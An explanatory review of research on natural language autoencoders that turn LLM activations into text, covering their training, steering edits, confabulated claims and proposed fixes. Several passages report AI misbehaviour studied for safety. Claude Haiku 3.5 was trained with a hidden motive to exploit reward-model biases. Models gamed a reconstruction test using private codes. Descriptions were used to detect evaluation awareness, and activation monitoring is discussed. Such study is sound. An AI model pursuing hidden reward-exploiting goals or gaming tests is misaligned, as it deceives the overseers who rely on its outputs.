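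An encoding probe can assess only the features on the researcher's list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the list with text that a model writes for each activation. An autoencoder turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is English text.

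An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation **h** in place of a token's embedding and writes a description *z* of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector R(*z*). The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors,

L = average of ‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²,

and the fraction of variance explained is

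1 − L / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²),

where **h̄** is the average activation. If activations are on average a squared distance of 0.50 from **h̄**, and the average rebuilding error is 0.15, the NLA explains 0.70 of the variance.

An unmodified copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the information a language model would probably use to predict the next words. In practice, these descriptions are summaries of the text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.

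The two parts then train together, without any summaries:

1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small rebuilding error more probable. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start.
4. The reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations more accurately from the same descriptions.

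This raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, answers based on descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations went from 83% to 86% accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests. Li and colleagues found the same problem with other verbalizers.

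In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The descriptions seem to have revealed something that Qwen had worked out from the text but couldn't report when asked.

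### What happens when researchers edit the description

A researcher can change a description and test whether the change affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and had it write the second. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the hidden state at the line break, before the model began the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

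They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor then produced one vector from the original description and one from the edited version, and they added the difference Δ to the model's hidden state at the line break:

**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as **h**, however small Δ is. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the hidden state entirely with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

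The test shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a change that influences the model in the expected way, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the difference vector in these experiments contains the content of the edit. The model may therefore respond to it much as it would to an added instruction. Adding "mouse" might make the model produce "mouse" regardless of which rhyme it was going to use.

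A second edit avoids part of this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. With the resulting vector, the model gave more odd numbers than with a random vector, although the word "penalty" doesn't itself favour odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the hidden state is causally connected to the choice, but argue that it could represent the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output rather than a belief about rewards. The experiment also doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

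Descriptions can be useful even without such a test, because an investigator can treat them as hypotheses. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

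In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This finding doesn't depend on whether the descriptions were accurate.

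### How many of the claims are true?

The description of the carrot couplet also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check them against the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of those about particular people, places or other entities, and 24% of those about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text.

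True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Because true claims helped reconstruction more, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce false claims, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

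For some other models, the rate rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models. As the fraction of variance explained rose during training, so did a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

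Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. These figures may overstate the errors, because a description can be right about what the model expects to come next even if the text so far doesn't support it. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

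A description can thus contain enough to identify a text while getting many particulars wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the two abilities separately. The test used the reconstructor to rebuild a vector from each candidate description, then picked the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right description with one claim changed to something false, it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

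Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one. Since many claims in such descriptions are false, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%. The test therefore doesn't show exactly how well the reconstructor can detect a false claim, but it does show that excellent results at identifying activations are weak evidence about individual claims.

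### Why false descriptions can work

The loss depends only on the original and rebuilt activations, not on whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld call this the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. For example, a verbalizer might write "dog" for texts about dogs and "bread" for texts about bread, and the reconstructor might turn each word back into the right activation. If both parts swapped the two words, the verbalizer would write "bread" for texts about dogs and the reconstructor would turn "bread" into the dog activation. The loss would stay the same even though every description would be false.

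The same is true of any one-to-one recoding π of the descriptions. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

R(π⁻¹(π(V(**h**)))) = R(V(**h**)).

The starting point favours true descriptions because both parts begin as language models that already associate the word "dog" with dogs. The warm start strengthens such associations, and the penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting point.

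Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested what happens when the summaries used for the warm start are false. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. Claude wrote the usual summaries for one NLA's warm start. For the other, Claude had instructions to make every statement false but related to the text. For example, when the text was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

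| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 new texts. The experimenters avoided the word "true" because nobody knows for certain what the activation encodes, and a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the model's computation.

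Training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. Training also made the first NLA's claims less plausible than they were after the warm start. An NLA can therefore reach a high fraction of variance explained even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

The experimenters offer two explanations. One is that a few true words provide most of the information used for rebuilding. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, matters far more for rebuilding than the other paragraphs. An NLA that the experimenters trained using only the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries reached 0.67.

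This supports the explanation, but it shows only that a normal final paragraph is enough, not that the NLA with the false start relied on the correctly quoted words. Deleting those words from its descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises would test that directly.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about textiles and another about exercise, the reconstructor can learn which false claims go with which texts. This is a looser version of swapping "dog" and "bread". Both explanations could be true, since correctly quoted words could identify the last token while the pattern of false claims conveys the topic.

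The experiment used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Even the NLA with the normal start made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so larger models may do better. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (0.61 compared with 0.70), which is another sign that this score doesn't track whether the claims are true.

### What training removes

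Joint training removed some of the content that the experimenters had planted. In one test, they ended every summary used in the warm start with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," and the verbalizer learned to repeat it each time. The sentence had disappeared from all the descriptions after fewer than 100 steps of joint training, about 12% of the total.

They then made the planted content harder to separate from the rest by telling Claude to work a love of Carthage into every summary. One summary likened a list's continuation to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, two out of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one of them about a graduate of Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

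The likely reason is the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it uses up tokens. Training therefore removes content that doesn't help reconstruction, whether it is true or false. A false claim can remain if it varies systematically with the text, because it can then help reconstruction.

Useful true claims can disappear for the same reason. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at indicating a book's historical period or a suitable technique for a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have replaced this information.

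Sparse autoencoders show a similar gap between rebuilding an activation and explaining it. They rebuild the activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, and researchers often interpret each direction as a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that versions in which some of the weights stayed random did about as well as fully trained ones on four common measures, so good scores on those measures don't show that training found meaningful directions.

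### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. But the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, with or without the description.

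Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor's task is to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.5), the candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about equally close. The reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to choose (1, 0), so the verbalizer gets credit for including it.

On all three models, the descriptions were about as useful as those from ordinary NLAs, and a smaller share of their claims was unsupported. That share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new reward, like the ordinary one, doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording.

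For 50 extra steps at the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded the verbalizer for true claims in its descriptions and penalized it for false ones, using a language model to check each claim against the text. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

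*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a more drastic proposal: train the target model so that a probe can decode chosen content, which gives researchers something to check a description against. The paper reports that models can pass the rebuilding test by conveying the gist or by using private codes, and that training aimed at the test led them to game it. Private codes don't seem to be a major problem in the NLAs that Anthropic studied, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly.

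### Claims about the model itself

Checking a description against the text works only for claims about the text. The descriptions that matter most for safety are about other things, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated such recognition in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

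Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this measure indirectly. They made test prompts more realistic, and they changed the hidden states by adding vectors that should strengthen or weaken the model's recognition of a test. The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the descriptions would change in the same way if the hidden states encoded only how artificial a prompt looks. These results therefore support using the descriptions to compare sets of prompts, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

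Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming findings by other methods. Still, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that examine activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to monitor only what they write. When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May, however, they required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.
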